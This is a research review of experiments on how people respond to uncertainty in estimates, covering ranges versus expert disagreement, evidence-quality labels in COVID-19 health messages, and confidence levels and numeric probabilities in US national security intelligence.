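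People who dislike disagreement among experts do not necessarily dislike ranges. In the brain-imaging study *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, 30 participants on average avoided conflict but slightly preferred ambiguity. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.29, which was not significant, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to almost 0.6.

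### Whether readers take a range for a disagreement

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice found that most of the harmful effects in 48 experiments, such as lower credibility, came from uncertainty in the form of disagreement. If an agency publishes a risk of "0.5 to 2%" without explaining the range, and readers assume that its experts disagree, the range could harm the agency more than the news and COVID-19 experiments suggest.

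Studies of conflict and imprecision cannot answer this question, because researchers nearly always tell participants where the range comes from. The insurers and the New York students knew whether the experts agreed, since the researchers were varying that agreement. In the main experiments on ordinary ranges, such as those for unemployment, researchers measured trust but didn't ask readers why they thought there was a range.

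The closest to a direct test of whether people attribute a range to expert disagreement is Johnson's survey of people living near factories in New Jersey. Most of them attributed the industry experts' range to ignorance or deception. Johnson and Slovic do not list disagreement among the answers, although the text referred to "experts" in the plural, which left room for it. A few respondents may have mentioned it and been counted among those who cited problems with data or analysis. The experts also represented an industry with an interest in a low figure, which may have led respondents to think about motives rather than disputes.

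Readers can judge a range as harshly as an expert disagreement without confusing the two. According to Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty*, people in Johnson and Slovic's studies tended to attribute uncertainty to incompetence or self-interested lying. People often explain expert disagreement the same way. Researchers do not always distinguish ranges from disagreement. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier interviews about a cancer risk given as a range as evidence of how people explain disputes between experts.

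On this limited evidence, people probably do not take a range from a single organisation as a sign that its experts disagree. More of them seem to conclude that the organisation does not know the risk or is hiding something. But one member of the Eugene focus groups wondered whether a critic of the EPA had supplied the range, and a range attributed to unnamed "experts" or "studies" might suggest a dispute to many more people. Researchers could test this by showing people the same range from one agency, a panel or unnamed experts, and asking them in an open question why the estimate is a range.

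### How people explain disagreement

When readers know that experts disagree, their reaction should depend on what they think causes the disagreement. They can still trust the experts if they blame the difficulty of the subject, but not if they blame incompetence or bias.

Johnson told his New Jersey respondents that experts often disagree over the size of industrial risks and asked them to choose from several reasons. Johnson and Slovic report that only 3% chose incompetence alone, while 18% chose the organisations that the experts work for, 14% chose limited scientific knowledge, and 55% said that all three played a part. People with no firm opinion could easily choose that last option, so we cannot tell how much weight those who chose it gave to each reason.

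Dieckmann and colleagues used a less direct method. They had 342 Americans each rate seven forecasts from a set of 56, one on each of seven subjects, including crime, health and terrorism. Examples were the suicide rate in 15 years and whether Miami will be under water within 50. Participants said how often experts disagree about such things. They also rated how complex and random the events are, how much experts know about them, and how competent, biased and open about uncertainty the experts are. The researchers then looked for which of these qualities best predicted the forecasts people saw as most disputed.

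The answer varied with the kind of participant:

| Group of participants | What best predicted perceived disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on numeracy and reasoning tests | Less competent experts |
| Higher scores on numeracy and reasoning tests | Complexity, randomness and biased experts |
| Said they knew little about the subject | Less competent experts |
| Said they knew more about the subject | Biased experts |

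Dieckmann and colleagues expected people who knew more about a subject to be more forgiving of expert disagreement, because they would understand how hard it is to forecast. Instead, these people associated disagreement with private interests and ideology. Only those with high test scores, who tended to have more education, associated it with complexity and randomness, though they also associated it with bias.

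These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who already think little of economists, for example, may assume that economists disagree a lot. The analysis also compared average ratings of forecasts, not the reasons that any individual gave. Among people with low test scores, the experts' perceived competence explained only 11% of the variation in how much disagreement people perceived from one forecast to another.

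Earlier interviews in Finland about food additives had almost the opposite result. Less educated people tended to attribute expert disagreement to the difficulty of obtaining scientific knowledge, while more educated people tended to attribute it to self-interest. Dieckmann and colleagues point out that people may answer more politely when an interviewer asks them directly, and that a dispute about whether additives are harmful differs from one about the future. Both studies found that better-informed or better-educated people suspected bias, so that finding is safer to rely on.

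People can also misjudge how much experts disagree. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes two experiments in which reading comments from experts on both sides distorted people's impression of the consensus, even though they had all the information they needed to correct it. One issue was whether a carbon tax would be an efficient way to cut emissions. Of 100 economists, 93 agreed that it would, five were uncertain and two disagreed.

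A range built from experts' highest and lowest estimates could mislead people in a similar way, and it contains even less information. If 99 engineers put a dam's risk of failure at about 1% and one puts it at 20%, the statement "experts' estimates run from 1% to 20%" is accurate, but a reader could easily picture two groups of equal size.

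## Health evidence labelled as low quality

The evidence behind an estimate may be weak for several reasons, including expert disagreement. Health agencies often combine these reasons into a single evidence-quality label, which expresses indirect uncertainty. GRADE, a common system, rates evidence from "very low" to "high" and lowers the rating if, for example, the studies were small or covered a different group of people. In June 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a graphic on avoiding COVID-19 that labelled the evidence for physical distancing "moderate" and the evidence for face masks and eye protection "low".

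### A death rate with and without a label

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested quality labels in three experiments with 1,942, 2,155 and 2,392 British adults between April and July 2020. All participants read an estimate of how many people would die out of every 100 in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19. The estimate was eight in April, and the researchers updated it for the later experiments. The control group read only this estimate, while the other groups also read a short statement about the quality of the evidence.

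Participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the figure was. They also said how likely they were to base their own decisions on it, and how far the government should. The effects, compared with no label, were:

| Experiment | Quality of the evidence | Trust in the number (*d*) | Use in decisions (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Uncertain", experts disagree | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 1 | "Uncertain", lack of data | −0.28 | −0.19 |
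| 2 | "Could be high or could be low" | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| 2 | "Fairly certain", experts agree | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| 2 | "Fairly certain", much data | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| 3 | "Low" | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| 3 | "Low", experts disagree | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| 3 | "Low", lack of data | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| 3 | "Could be high or could be low" | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| 3 | "High" | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | "High", experts agree | +0.18 | +0.03 |

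Every unfavourable label lowered both trust and intended use, but the effects were modest. There was a 56% to 60% chance that a randomly chosen reader who saw the figure alone would trust it more than one who saw it with an unfavourable label.

Some of the falls in the third experiment were not statistically significant. For example, "low, because experts disagree" lowered trust by 0.23, which was not significant, although a nearly equal fall in the first experiment was significant. The third experiment had only about 300 people per group, compared with about 650 in the first, and its analysis corrected for many more comparisons, so the two results agree much better than the difference in significance suggests.

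People who rely less on the figure when making decisions may be no less cautious. After reading that the evidence is poor, one person may ignore "8 in 100" because the true rate could be lower, while another may stay at home because it could be higher. The question about basing decisions on the figure cannot distinguish between these two reactions.

### Advice on eye protection

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues asked more directly about behaviour in two American trials in September and October 2020, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (2021). They adapted the *Lancet* graphic, which showed a 16% chance of infection or transmission without eye protection and 5.5% with it. They chose eye protection because Americans were already arguing about masks and distancing.

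In the first trial, 949 people saw the evidence described as either "low" or "high". Those who saw "low" trusted the information less (*d* = 0.39), thought eye protection less effective (*d* = 0.27) and were less likely to say they would wear it in busy public places (*d* = 0.18). Whether the graphic used the word "quality" or "certainty" made no difference, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand. The label had a stronger effect on trust and perceived effectiveness among more numerate people.

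The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

| | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Compared with no label, a "low" quality label significantly reduced trust (*d* = 0.25) and perceived effectiveness (*d* = 0.19). None of the differences in intention were significant.

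### How readers treat an unlabelled number

Schneider and colleagues concluded from the American trials that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality, because the "high" label made no significant difference. But the "high" group gave higher ratings than the unlabelled group on all three questions. In the British experiments, all four favourable labels also raised trust at least slightly, one of them significantly. In both the second American trial and the third British experiment, trust in the unlabelled number was about a third of the way down from "high" to "low". Readers seem to assume that unlabelled evidence is fairly good, though not quite as good as evidence labelled "high".

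Readers who see no quality label clearly do not treat the quality of the evidence as unknown. The statement that the quality "could be high or could be low" gives almost no information about the evidence, yet it lowered trust about as much as the "low" label did. Schneider and colleagues had predicted a fall because of ambiguity aversion. They also suggest that people normally presume a published figure is reliable, so any mention of doubtful quality alerts them to a problem. The second explanation fits better, because ambiguity aversion is a preference between options, and participants had no options to choose between.

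How much readers assume about the quality of unlabelled evidence probably depends on the claim and who makes it. The British texts named no source, so participants had no particular organisation to distrust. Schneider and colleagues also point out that a missing label might seem suspicious where labels are standard.

Readers can be sceptical of an unlabelled claim if it sounds doubtful. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Among readers whose version did not explicitly describe the certainty of the evidence or give a margin of error, 67% of Americans and 81% of Norwegians agreed that not enough was known to be sure. They may have found the idea odd, and even this version used cautious words such as "probably".

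### Silence or a label

A communicator with weak evidence cannot honestly label it "high", so the relevant comparison is between "low" and no label. In the American trial, the "low" label reduced trust and perceived effectiveness by about a quarter of a standard deviation or less compared with no label. Its effect on intended behaviour is unclear, because the average intention to wear eye protection was almost the same in both groups but the confidence interval included a fall of about a third of a point. The clearer drop in intention in the first American trial came from comparing "low" with "high".

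Holst and colleagues found more evidence of an effect on intentions. In Norway, 23% of people who read the version without explicit uncertainty said they would be likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge of COVID-19. Describing the uncertainty in plain language reduced that share by 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on whether the text also gave a margin of error. In the United States, the share was 36% without explicit uncertainty and fell by about 20 points when the text included both plain language and a margin of error.

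Public health officials may therefore be tempted not to mention that evidence is weak, especially if they want people to take a precaution. That omission would also influence readers, who could then assume the evidence is better than it is. Schneider and colleagues argue that patients making their own medical decisions must be told how good the evidence is. For public health advice, they suggest admitting that the evidence is weak and explaining why the advice is still sensible, for instance because the precaution carries little risk. This might limit the loss of trust, but they did not test it.

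Another option is to leave out the number. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) suggest that health information could call a treatment's effect unclear when the evidence is of low or very low quality. This avoids false precision, but it is less useful for something like the death rate in a new epidemic, because people need a figure to plan around.

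### Whether the reason matters

In the British experiments, the reason the evidence was poor made little difference to trust. Expert disagreement and a lack of data lowered trust by almost the same amount in the first experiment and by exactly the same amount in the third. Giving either reason seemed to weaken the effect of the "low" label slightly, with trust falling by 0.23 instead of 0.31, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

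This is surprising given how badly people responded to conflicting experts in other studies. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, also found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility on average, while reporting disagreement slightly lowered it. One explanation is that participants in the British experiments only read a phrase such as "there is disagreement between experts", which is much less vivid than two forecasts of 10 and 40 inches. Schneider and colleagues suggest showing readers the conflicting estimates in future work. They also suspect that the word "low" had such a strong effect that the reason given for it made little difference.

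Büchter and colleagues tested reasons without such a label. They had 1,633 Germans imagine that they had tinnitus and read about a fictional drug, Oroxil. Most versions said that studies "indicate" the drug may help but that its pros and cons "cannot be fully judged". Some then gave a reason:

- the manufacturer had not published all its studies
- the participants had all been exposed to loud noise at work
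- only a few people had taken part

The choice of reason did not significantly affect how effective people thought the drug was or whether they would take it. Giving all three reasons made people somewhat more doubtful than giving two, with 47% rather than 56% saying the drug might help. But responses to three reasons did not differ significantly from responses to one, so this result is weak.

Even when the text said that studies "show" the drug can reduce tinnitus, only 15% of readers considered the benefit proven, and 52% said it might help. These answers may reflect the drug's limited effect rather than doubt about the evidence. The text also gave response rates, which showed that the drug helped only a small share of patients, and "it may help" is a reasonable description of a drug that certainly works for a few people. Büchter and colleagues think many readers do not distinguish between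 the size of an effect and the quality of the evidence for it, in which case readers could understand what the text says about the studies without knowing how to use it.

### Warnings on a medical website

Online tools that estimate a patient's prospects often carry milder warnings than "low quality". Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, tested whether such warnings reduce trust and whether a respected institution's logo changes their effect. After a pilot, they ran one experiment with 1,777 people in the UK and another with 2,068 people internationally.

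Participants imagined that they had kidney cancer and chose between monitoring it and having part of the kidney removed. They then saw the output of an online tool, answered questions about it and chose again. Each person saw one of 12 versions, which combined three warnings with four logos:

| Warning | Logo |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| "The true benefits to you may be higher or lower", because other factors matter | University of Cambridge |
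| The estimates are "less well tested" for people like you | National Health Service (NHS) |
| | GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company |

In the UK, the warnings had no significant effect on trust in the tool. In the international experiment, "less well tested" lowered average trust only slightly, from 5.08 to 4.95. The effect of the logo did not depend on the warning in either experiment, although it had seemed to in the pilot. Neither the warnings nor the logos predicted whether people in the UK changed their choice of treatment.

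Participants' existing trust in institutions mattered much more than the warnings and logos. In the UK, the warnings and logos together explained less than 1% of the variation in how trustworthy people found the tool. Adding people's general trust in doctors, scientists, universities and drug companies raised this to 9%. Among participants who had first chosen monitoring, the more trusting were also more likely to switch to surgery after seeing the tool.

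Recchia and colleagues conclude that a communicator who wants readers to discount weak evidence may have to call it "low" quality. That is plausible, but the studies differed in more than wording. The British death-rate text was only a few sentences long, so the label was hard to miss, whereas the medical tool had a whole page of information. Its readers may also have seen "less well tested" for people like them as a minor gap in a good tool. Putting a "low quality" label on the tool's page would show whether the wording explains the different results.

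Participants who found the kidney cancer scenario unrealistic trusted the tool less, and perceived realism explained more of the variation in that trust than trust in institutions did. Real patients might therefore respond differently to the tool and its warnings.

### When a fall in trust is the right response

If the evidence for a number is poor, people should rely on it less. A fall in trust after a "low quality" label is therefore at least partly intended. It becomes a problem if people discount the number too much or lose trust in other claims that have good evidence.

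The British experiments cannot show whether the falls in trust were too large or too small, because there was no correct level of trust to compare people's answers with. By July 2020, evidence on the death rate varied so much that Schneider and colleagues felt they could call its quality high, low or uncertain without misleading anybody.

Lower perceived effectiveness is also hard to judge without knowing what people believed beforehand. Suppose a reader expected eye protection to cut the 16% risk to 14%, and then saw the figure of 5.5%. If the evidence were excellent, the reader might accept 5.5%. If it were weak, they could reasonably give it half weight and settle on about 10%, so the "low" label should make eye protection seem less effective. But a reader who had expected a risk of 2% and gave the weak evidence the same weight would settle on about 4%, so the label should make eye protection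 seem more effective to them.

Some readers wrongly treat weak evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. A participant in *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, which concerned summaries for groups that write clinical guidelines, warned that people can misread "very low certainty" in this way. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to ask separately how effective people think a measure is and how sure they are. Otherwise, they could not tell someone who has misread the label and become confident that eye protection is useless from someone who has only become less sure that it works.

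Prior beliefs also affect trust. In experiments on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather, Dries and colleagues found that stating uncertainty raised trust among people who disagreed with a finding and lowered it among those who agreed. Sceptics may reasonably find a cautious claim more believable.

Holst and colleagues came closest to measuring whether readers responded correctly, because they decided in advance what readers of their summary should conclude. When asked how sure one could be about the benefit of glasses, readers should have answered "mixed but more unsure than sure". In the United States, 21% chose this answer when the summary left out the certainty of the evidence, and 37% did when the summary described it in plain language. In Norway the figures were 42% and 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a margin of error to the plain-language version reduced correct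 answers to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, as more people chose "very unsure". Researchers who measured only trust could have mistaken this overreaction for better understanding.

A fuller test would use several health claims from the same agency, some backed by strong evidence and some by weak. Researchers would record people's beliefs before and after they read the claims, with and without labels. If the labels work, trust should fall for the weak claims but not for the strong ones, and people's estimates should move closer to what later, better studies found. If trust falls for the strong claims too, the agency's openness about weak evidence has also reduced trust in its strong evidence.

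## Intelligence estimates given to national security officials

Officials who receive an intelligence estimate may have to decide whether to send soldiers into danger, while a member of the public who reads that the evidence for a health measure is "low quality" can usually ignore the measure with little consequence. Officials also often have the option of waiting. American intelligence reports give them a probability, usually in words such as "likely", and may add a confidence level of low, moderate or high. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, note that little research has examined how intelligence professionals interpret these terms.

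### Three meanings of confidence

Official American guidelines define confidence by a mixture of things, including the number and quality of sources, gaps in knowledge and the possibility of deception. It is hard to see how one scale could represent them all. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, replace the scale with three separate questions about an estimate:

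- *Reliability of available evidence*: how far does the estimate rest on facts about the case, and how far on what the analyst already believed?
- *Range of reasonable opinion*: how far apart are the estimates that a sensible person could give?
- *Responsiveness to new information*: how much does the analyst expect the estimate to change with further study, given the time and resources available?

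Reliability is a form of indirect uncertainty, and the range of opinion is a form of direct uncertainty. Responsiveness describes how the estimate might change.

An estimate can rate well on one of these and badly on another: the evidence behind it, the range of opinion about it, and how much further study would change it. An analyst with strong prior beliefs may see no room for disagreement about a hostile government's plans despite having almost no evidence. Climate scientists have rigorous simulations, but different models give substantially different answers. The chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to wide disagreement, yet another month of study would hardly change anyone's estimate. Labeling the war estimate "low confidence" would correctly describe the evidence and the range of opinion, but would wrongly suggest that it is worth waiting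 for a better one.

A "high confidence" label can be just as unclear. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant either that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was probable.

People without training can tell the three kinds of confidence apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 American online workers to make political forecasts and rate each one for all three kinds on five-point scales. Participants gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and for a quarter of forecasts their ratings differed by at least three points. The differences also followed a pattern. When estimating Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, for instance, participants thought that their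 evidence was unusually reliable and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

### A reactor in Syria and a compound in Pakistan

In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden recalled in his memoir that he had no doubt the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the other parts of the programme, such as a plant for reprocessing the fuel, so he could conclude this only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike very difficult to justify, and that the United States would not attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that intelligence officials later used the same "low-confidence"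 label in public.

If Hayden's account is accurate, Bush heard a very high probability together with a low confidence level, and acted on the confidence level. But he had other reasons to wait. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the threat would not have been imminent even if the evidence had been perfect. The United States could also keep watching the site, which Israel bombed later that year, with little downside. Bush might have made the same decision after a "high confidence" briefing.

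President Obama heard several estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put it at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas his own experience with the Iraq estimates had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama would not have learned from a range of "60 to 95%" that the two men disagreed about how far to trust such evidence.

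Friedman told WUSF (2014) that by putting the odds that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 50–50, Obama implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates, of 30 or 40%. For example, a weighted average of 40% and 95% is 50% only if the 40% estimate gets about 82% of the weight. Friedman would have given the president a weighted average of people's views and stated separately how confident they were.

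Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one number, and that a confidence statement is most useful when it indicates how far that number might move. For example, in a simplified version of the bin Laden decision, suppose a raid gains one unit if he is there and loses two units if he is not, and that 60% and 95% are equally credible estimates of the chance that he is there. The average is 77.5%, so the expected value of raiding now is 0.775 × 1 − 0.225 × 2 = 0.325, the same as if everybody had agreed on 77.5%.

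The spread matters if waiting could show which estimate is right. At 60% the raid has a negative expected value, so the president would call it off and get zero. At 95% its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. Since the two estimates are equally likely, the expected value of waiting is 0.425, which is 0.1 more than raiding immediately. That gain would have to outweigh the chance of bin Laden leaving in the meantime. If no new information is coming, waiting gains nothing, however much the analysts disagree.

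Obama's timing fits this reasoning. In autumn 2010 he asked officials to find other ways to learn who lived in the compound. By the following spring the officials had run out of feasible methods, and the occupants might have noticed the surveillance or moved. Friedman and Zeckhauser say the only major element of uncertainty that had changed was the estimate's responsiveness to new information.

However, an average hides the differences between analysts' estimates. If Obama had heard only "77.5%", he would have had no reason to question Morell, whose answer was important to how he thought about the decision. An official who doubts that the analysts have weighted each other's views properly needs to see the separate estimates.

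### The experiment at the National War College

In August 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three kinds of confidence on 223 mid-career professionals taking a compulsory course at the National War College in Washington. About a third were civilians from national security agencies, 12% were officers from other countries, and most of the rest were American officers. The response rate was 88%, which is high for a survey of officials.

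Each participant considered three proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a report of a terrorist plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that five Americans were inside a rural compound at either 60% or 75%. The text then described each kind of confidence, in random order and with randomly chosen wording:

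| Kind of confidence | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | "a large amount of" reliable evidence | "little" reliable evidence |
| Range of opinion | "minimal" disagreement among the analysts | "significant" disagreement among the analysts |
| Responsiveness | the assessment would not substantially change with further investigation | the assessment could substantially change |

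Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements: that decision makers should approve the proposal, that they should gather more information first, that acting on this information would be ethically problematic, and that the action would be hard to defend to the public.

Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for the proposals. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so reliability probably mattered too. Reliability had its largest effect on how hard officials thought the action would be to defend in public, which fits Bush's reaction to the Syrian briefing.

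Responsiveness had its largest effect on willingness to delay, where it mattered twice as much as it did for any other answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser also looked at how it combined with disagreement. These are the average ratings of support for gathering more information first:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

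Disagreement raised support for delay by 0.70 points (*d* of about 0.4) when the analysts did not expect their estimate to change, but made no significant difference when they thought it could. The contrast between these results is less certain than either looks alone, as a rough calculation from the spread of answers suggests that chance would produce a contrast this large about one time in 25.

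Friedman and Zeckhauser think officials follow a sensible two-step rule, first asking whether waiting would produce information and, if it would not, still hesitating when the analysts disagree. But the bin Laden calculation implies the opposite, that disagreement should make delay more attractive when further work could settle it and make no difference when it could not. Perhaps officials doubted that analysts who disagreed significantly had nothing more to learn. They may also have wanted the analysts to agree before they took responsibility for a raid, since disagreement also made the action look politically harder.

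In this experiment, "range of opinion" meant disagreement among analysts, which is closer to conflict than to imprecision. No participant saw a numerical range. Every text also included all three confidence statements, so no group saw the probability alone. The results show how officials' responses to "significant" and "minimal" disagreement differ, but not whether mentioning disagreement at all makes officials more cautious.

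The cautious choice also depends on the scenario. In the hostage and drone scenarios, a cautious official waits. With the reported plot, restricting air travel is itself a precaution, and an official who doubts the warning may do nothing about a real threat. The published averages combine the three scenarios, although support varied widely, from 4.9 for the rescue to 2.7 for the travel restrictions. The insurers who faced conflicting flood estimates could protect themselves by charging more, but officials do not always have such an obvious safe option.

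Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against using their results to predict how large any effect would be on a real decision. A one-paragraph scenario leaves out most of the pressures on a president, and the strength of phrases such as "little reliable evidence" is arbitrary. Participants also tend to give surveys limited attention, though that should have made the effects harder to find. The texts were also unusually clear, and Friedman and Zeckhauser know of no real case in which officials discussed all three kinds of confidence together. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what information officials could use than of how they respond to an ordinary "low confidence" label.

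### Numbers in place of words

Many intelligence agencies avoid numerical probabilities. A leading textbook on intelligence warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". If so, officials who read "65%" should be more willing to act, and less interested in further information, than those who read "likely". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this prediction on two groups of officials and a large sample of online workers.

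The main group of officials was 208 people at the National War College. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, with all the probabilities either in words or in percentages. The scenarios came in pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions. In the neutral hostage scenario, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a compound in Syria and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could get them out alive if so. A second group of 199 officials, at another military education programme, read only this neutral hostage scenario. The change in support for acting when numbers replaced words was as follows, on a seven-point scale:

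| Participants | All scenarios | Neutral hostage scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | not tested | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online workers | −0.45 | −0.98 |

Numbers did not make people more willing to act overall in any sample. In the second group of officials, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 (*d* of about 0.5) and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11, a similar-sized effect. Friedman and colleagues report that numbers also raised willingness to wait in the other samples, but less strongly.

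These results do not support the fear that numbers encourage rash decisions. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes largely from one scenario. In the main group of officials, support fell significantly only in the neutral hostage scenario, and the average changes for the drone strike and the aid plan were close to zero. The online workers reacted more consistently, but they were not officials.

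Numbers may have reduced support for the rescue because they implied worse odds than the words did. The researchers turned each word into a percentage by taking roughly the middle of its band on an official scale, which made "unlikely" 35%. But according to an earlier review they cite, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. Officials who read the words in the usual way would have thought the rescue had a 59% chance of success (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians. Those who read the numbers saw a 52% chance of success and a 35% chance of harming civilians. The word version included the scale, however, which may have corrected this impression for some readers.

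Both versions also began by stressing that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. This caveat may have kept the numbers from seeming too scientific, so a briefing that gave percentages without it could have a different effect.

### How officials judge uncertainty themselves

Officials combine the estimates they receive with their own beliefs. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how good their unaided judgements are. He collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials of more than 40 NATO allies and partners, at four military education institutions. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

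The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering 50% every time.

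The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever possibility they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Officials may therefore start with too high an estimate of the risk of an attack when asked for the chance that one will happen, and too low an estimate when asked for the chance that nothing will happen.

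Overconfidence could affect how officials read a range. People who think they know an answer to within a few percentage points may see an honest range of 10 to 60% as evasive, or give it too little weight against their own view. Friedman did not test this, because his participants were asked to produce estimates, not read them. He did find that officials can quickly become less certain. A random subset spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before answering. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the control group, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers.

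These were quick survey answers, and official estimates usually go through more checks. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, in which the forecasts turned out to be underconfident. An official may therefore read an agency's cautious estimate while holding an overconfident opinion of their own.

In a second experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, officials who gave their own probability estimates as percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven phrases, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse. The difference came mainly from the weakest performers and was not significant among officials with above-average accuracy.

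### A single percentage compared with a range

None of these experiments on officials compared a single percentage with a numerical range. *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) made that comparison, but with students. In one experiment, 87 people, mostly graduate and law students at the University of Oregon, each read four mock intelligence reports about possible terrorist attacks. One report only summarized the evidence. The others added a probability of 1%, 5% or 10% and a worst-case estimate of the harm.

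A third of the students saw a plain probability, a third saw it as a degree of certainty ("we are 5% sure"), and a third saw a best estimate with a range. For the 5% estimate, the range ran from 1 to 10%. Dieckmann then asked for their own impression of the chance of an attack. The ordinary averages were similar whatever the format, between 19 and 27%, but a few very high answers had pulled up the averages for the single numbers. A measure that gives less weight to extreme answers is a better guide to the typical reader:

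| Stated best estimate | "The probability is" | "We are this sure" | Best estimate with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| 5% | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 24% |

Typical readers of a single number stayed close to it, while typical readers of a range thought an attack much more likely than the best estimate. Each group had only 29 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, as the fall from 22% to 13% when the stated risk rose suggests. Still, attention to the worst case cannot fully explain the pattern, because the typical answer for "1 to 10%" was above 10%. The students may have found the range hard to use and relied on a general impression of danger, although their answers depended less on how convincing they found the written evidence when they had a range.

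The range had little effect on the students' opinion of the source. They rated the source's credibility at 4.94 on an eleven-point scale when it gave a range, compared with 5.30 and 5.09 for the two kinds of single number, and found the range about as useful as the plain probability. In an earlier experiment by Dieckmann, about 300 readers also rated a range about the same as other numerical formats on usefulness, knowledge and trust. They rated it higher when the best estimate was 20% than when it was 5%, perhaps because ranges of very small probabilities are harder to interpret.

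Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, concluded from three such studies that decision makers are "not necessarily 'ambiguity averse'" about forecasts. This fits how the student readers rated the source and the usefulness of the reports. But the students did not have to choose between a known and an unknown risk, or decide whether to pay for extra security. If they had acted on their own impressions of the chance of an attack, those who saw a range might well have been more cautious.

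Officials might react as the students did. In the experiment on words and numbers, officials and online workers gave broadly similar answers. Friedman also found that officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. But officials can ask an analyst where a range came from, as Obama asked Morell, and they have not been able to do this in any experiment.

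## Trust after a forecast is revised or fails

In most experiments on trust, people read a number once and rate it immediately, before it can turn out to be wrong. The main practical argument for stating uncertainty is that it helps preserve trust if the number later changes. If a health agency announces that a vaccine is 60% effective and the figure turns out to be 50%, people may decide that the agency was careless or dishonest. If it had announced "60%, range 50 to 70%", the new figure would be within the range they expected.

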